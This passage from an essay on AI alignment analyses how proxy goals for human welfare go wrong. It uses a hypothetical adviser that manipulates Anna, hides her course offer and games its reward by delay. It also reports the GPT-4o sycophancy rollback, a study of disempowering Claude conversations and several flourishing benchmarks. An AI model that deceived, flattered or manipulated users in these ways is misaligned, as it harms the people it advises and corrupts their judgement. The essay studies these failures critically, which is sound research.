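The obvious fix is to add the missing losses to the goal. Regret seems a good candidate because people can report it. But suppose an AI adviser's goal is to minimise all the regret Anna will ever feel, and at thirty-five she asks it whether to sign the report.

The adviser might tell Anna not to sign, but she may then regret losing her job. The adviser could reduce her regret further by persuading her to sign and convincing her that everybody signs such reports. If it expects a regret of 2 from refusing, 6 from signing with a bad conscience and 0 from signing with an easy one, it will choose the last. A drug that blunts guilt would serve the same purpose. The people the report endangers affect the calculation only if Anna would regret harming them.

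The adviser could prevent regret about the music even more easily, by hiding the letter that offers her a place on the course. Regret tends to grow with opportunity, so removing choices would help a system built to prevent regret meet its goal. Such a system could also start earlier by teaching gifted children not to expect much, and Rosa, the contented cannery worker, would count as one of its successes.

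Giving regret only a small weight in the goal may not prevent this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can stay at an intermediate stage, useful only as a step towards something valuable, or go on to the valuable thing itself. After reaching the valuable thing, the machine has to wait a very long time before it can earn any more reward. If the intermediate stage earns even a twentieth of the final reward, the machine earns the most by staying there for ever.

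Something similar could happen with Anna's remorse at sixty. Suppose an adviser earns 100 points when she writes to the regulator, and 5 points for each day she feels relieved because she has decided to write. If the adviser can earn nothing more for a year after she sends the letter, helping her send it earns 100 points over that year. The adviser would earn 1,825 points if she instead spent the year feeling relieved every day but never sent it. Relief was supposed to encourage her to write, but here scoring it rewards the adviser for delay.

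A goal of maximising realised potential has nearly the opposite faults. It would give an adviser a reason to push Anna into the composition course, keep her there even if she hated it, and then push her to learn Finnish. Even if she sincerely preferred a quiet life with her friends, the adviser would treat that preference only as an obstacle. Such an adviser would be far more paternalistic than an official who only lowered her score.

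It could also go wrong by reducing people's potential. On Masny's first formula, Anna scored −10 because her well-being of 5 fell 15 short of her potential. If someone had closed all the music schools before she was born, leaving 8 as the best life open to her, the gap would be 3 and her score would rise to 2, even though her well-being would still be 5. Masny proposed the formula as a theory of how good lives are, not as a target. Even a defender of the theory would have to specify which ways of closing the gap are legitimate before giving the formula to a machine as a goal.

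### User approval as a goal

Companies already train AI systems partly on people's approval, which is an incomplete measure of whether an answer is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

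OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

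OpenAI's own tests largely missed the problem. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a launch because of such impressions even when the numbers look good.

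This resembles the example in which a system stops counting development. The old mixture of signals gave honesty some protection, which weakened when another signal gained weight. But the case isn't a clean test of the theory, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon see through, but not with losses they never notice. If an adviser had talked untroubled Anna into signing, she would still rate it well twenty-five years later.

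### What users regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harms of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the first two authors worked. Other AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read people's private messages. A conversation counted as potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values.

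Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that such harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory the AI had endorsed. In 0.018%, people had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values, typically by sending messages the AI had written for them.

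Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. People who had sent the AI's messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". A system that minimised expressed regret would therefore learn to write better messages, but it would detect little of the harm from the conspiracy theories.

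But part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted against her values, so we would expect many people in that group to have regrets. They also couldn't follow anyone over time, so they would have missed believers who came to regret it months later and regretful people who soon forgot about it. We can learn from the study about regret that people mentioned to the AI, but very little about lasting regret over a life.

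Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which someone had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, so approval does capture some of the harm, mainly harm that people notice.

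Training an assistant on approval doesn't necessarily make it more disempowering. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts, designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, to test a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers that this model rated highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, whereas relying on raw thumbs-up ratings might have raised it considerably.

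Flattery seems to be most common where people's values are most involved. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 study quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anna's questions about her conscience might well belong to a similar category.

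Neither of Anna's losses fits neatly into the disempowerment study. If an assistant wrote a message for her agreeing to sign, that would be an action against her values. But Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. If an assistant composed Anna's music for her until she could no longer compose, that loss would count only if composing was part of how she lived by her values.

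### Testing for flourishing

Some researchers have responded with broader tests. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) scored 28 AI models on 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100, below the target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. All 28 models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

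The test combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. This penalizes neglect of any one area much more than an ordinary average does. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of 59. It works like the logarithms in the example with 12 hours, because the total approaches zero as any one score does.

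However, this protects only the areas on the list, and the choice of areas affects the results a good deal. Most of the list comes from a Harvard research programme that doesn't treat faith as a separate component of flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. It was the lowest-scoring area, and without it o3's score would have been 78. Using one's talents has no area of its own, although some of it might come under meaning.

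The questions also test only what a model says, so they don't measure what happens to the people it advises. More than three-quarters have a fixed right answer. Many of the health questions come from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition, and this knowledge is useful but doesn't by itself make anyone healthier.

The flourishing test also conflicts with the disempowerment study. If Anna asked whether she should sign, an assistant might help her think about what mattered to her and leave the decision to her, which Sharma and colleagues would generally approve of. But the flourishing test gives the lowest score to a response that defers or doesn't answer, as it does to a harmful one. A company that trained a model to do well on the test might therefore teach it to tell people what to do.

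More recent proposals look at what happens over time. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a simulated user talks with the model over several turns, and researchers can add or change the areas tested as evidence accumulates. But a simulated user has no life after the conversation that could go well or badly. *Position* (2026) recommends asking willing users again after days or weeks, and testing whether repeated use increases regret, entrenches a belief or makes people more reliant on the assistant. It proposes that developers could train models on these follow-up measures once researchers have validated them. If the measures included regret, a model might learn to prevent people from feeling it, so it would be safer to keep regret as a warning sign for humans to investigate.

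### A fuller list

The simplest remedy for an incomplete goal is to add the missing goods. In the example with 12 hours, a system that counts all three goods gets the full 6. But the designers may have missed a fourth good, such as friendship. The best division would then be 3 hours for each good, for a total of 6.9, while a system that counts only three would still get 6. With square roots, each missing good added to the list raises the total. With logarithms, leaving out even one good allows an unlimited loss, so a long list may make the designers too confident.

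*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues for reporting a profile with several dimensions and no single total. The profile would show who gains and who loses compared with a world without the AI system, in what way, and how sure anyone can be. A council could then see that a scheme had raised comfort and reduced opportunities to learn music. But a machine can't choose between two mixed outcomes from a profile alone. Someone still has to decide which is better, and if that person gives the machine a set of weights, the result is another single goal, with the added difficulty of estimating the weights.

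### A goal that people can revise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything outside its goal. If each good starts with 2 hours and 6 go to waste, a system that counts comfort and integrity but has to leave development at 2 will end with a total welfare of 5.9, which is better than at the start. But the system has to leave alone many goods that nobody has listed. The rule also preserves whatever was wrong to begin with. Rosa has no opportunity to study music, and a system that improved her comfort and changed nothing else would leave her without one.

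The other remedy is to let people revise the goal regularly. Each time, they tell the machine to pursue the goods where a small increase would do the most good for the resources required. This reliably improves matters if the machine doesn't waste resources, move faster than people can react, or prevent them from changing the goal. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

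The two remedies work best together. Suppose comfort has 9 hours, integrity 2 and development 1, so that welfare is 5.41. People first let the machine move hours between comfort, where an extra hour adds least to welfare, and development, where it adds most. Each gets 5 hours, integrity keeps its 2, and welfare rises to 5.89. People then let the machine move hours between comfort and integrity. Each gets 3.5 hours, and welfare rises to 5.98. Further rounds bring welfare as close to 6 as people want, even though the machine's goal is never complete.

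All this assumes that people can tell what they lack. OpenAI corrected its update within days because signs of the problem soon appeared. But nobody would complain to the company about a talent they had forgotten, and the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who believed the conspiracy theories were mostly satisfied. Revising a goal works well when somebody notices the loss, whether that is the person herself or an outside observer.

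### Norms in place of a welfare target

A more radical remedy is to stop giving machines people's welfare or preferences as a target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and some values can't be traded against each other on one scale. Anna may therefore be rational if she refuses to say how many hours of comfort her integrity is worth, but the example with 12 hours can't represent that refusal.

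An assistant that behaved like a good careers adviser would tell Anna about the composition course, including how many composers struggle for money. It would say plainly that the report looked misleading and might endanger people. It would leave the decisions to her but refuse to help write anything misleading. It wouldn't need to calculate how good each life would be, and it couldn't hide the offer from Anna to spare her regret, because good advisers don't do that.

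Norms have gaps too. If Anna's employer supplied the assistant, the company might define its role as helping staff finish reports on time, which would again leave out the engineers' integrity. Negotiating norms helps only if the people who use the report have a say, not just the company. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods rely on a fixed record of what people preferred when researchers collected the data.

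Respecting people's choices can also leave them worse off. A good adviser would let Anna turn down the course even if she would have been far better off as a composer. An adviser that only responded to requests might do nothing for Rosa, since she has never asked about music. A good teacher's norms would suit her better, because teachers tell pupils about things they didn't know they could want, and the pupils can still say no.

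This approach seems better than any welfare score for an AI assistant that advises one person at a time, because the assistant's worst effects on Anna would come from deceiving her or taking decisions away from her, and norms can forbid both directly. A health service still needs a measure such as QALYs to choose between treatments, but it can also require doctors to tell patients the truth and get their consent, even when a comforting lie would raise the score.
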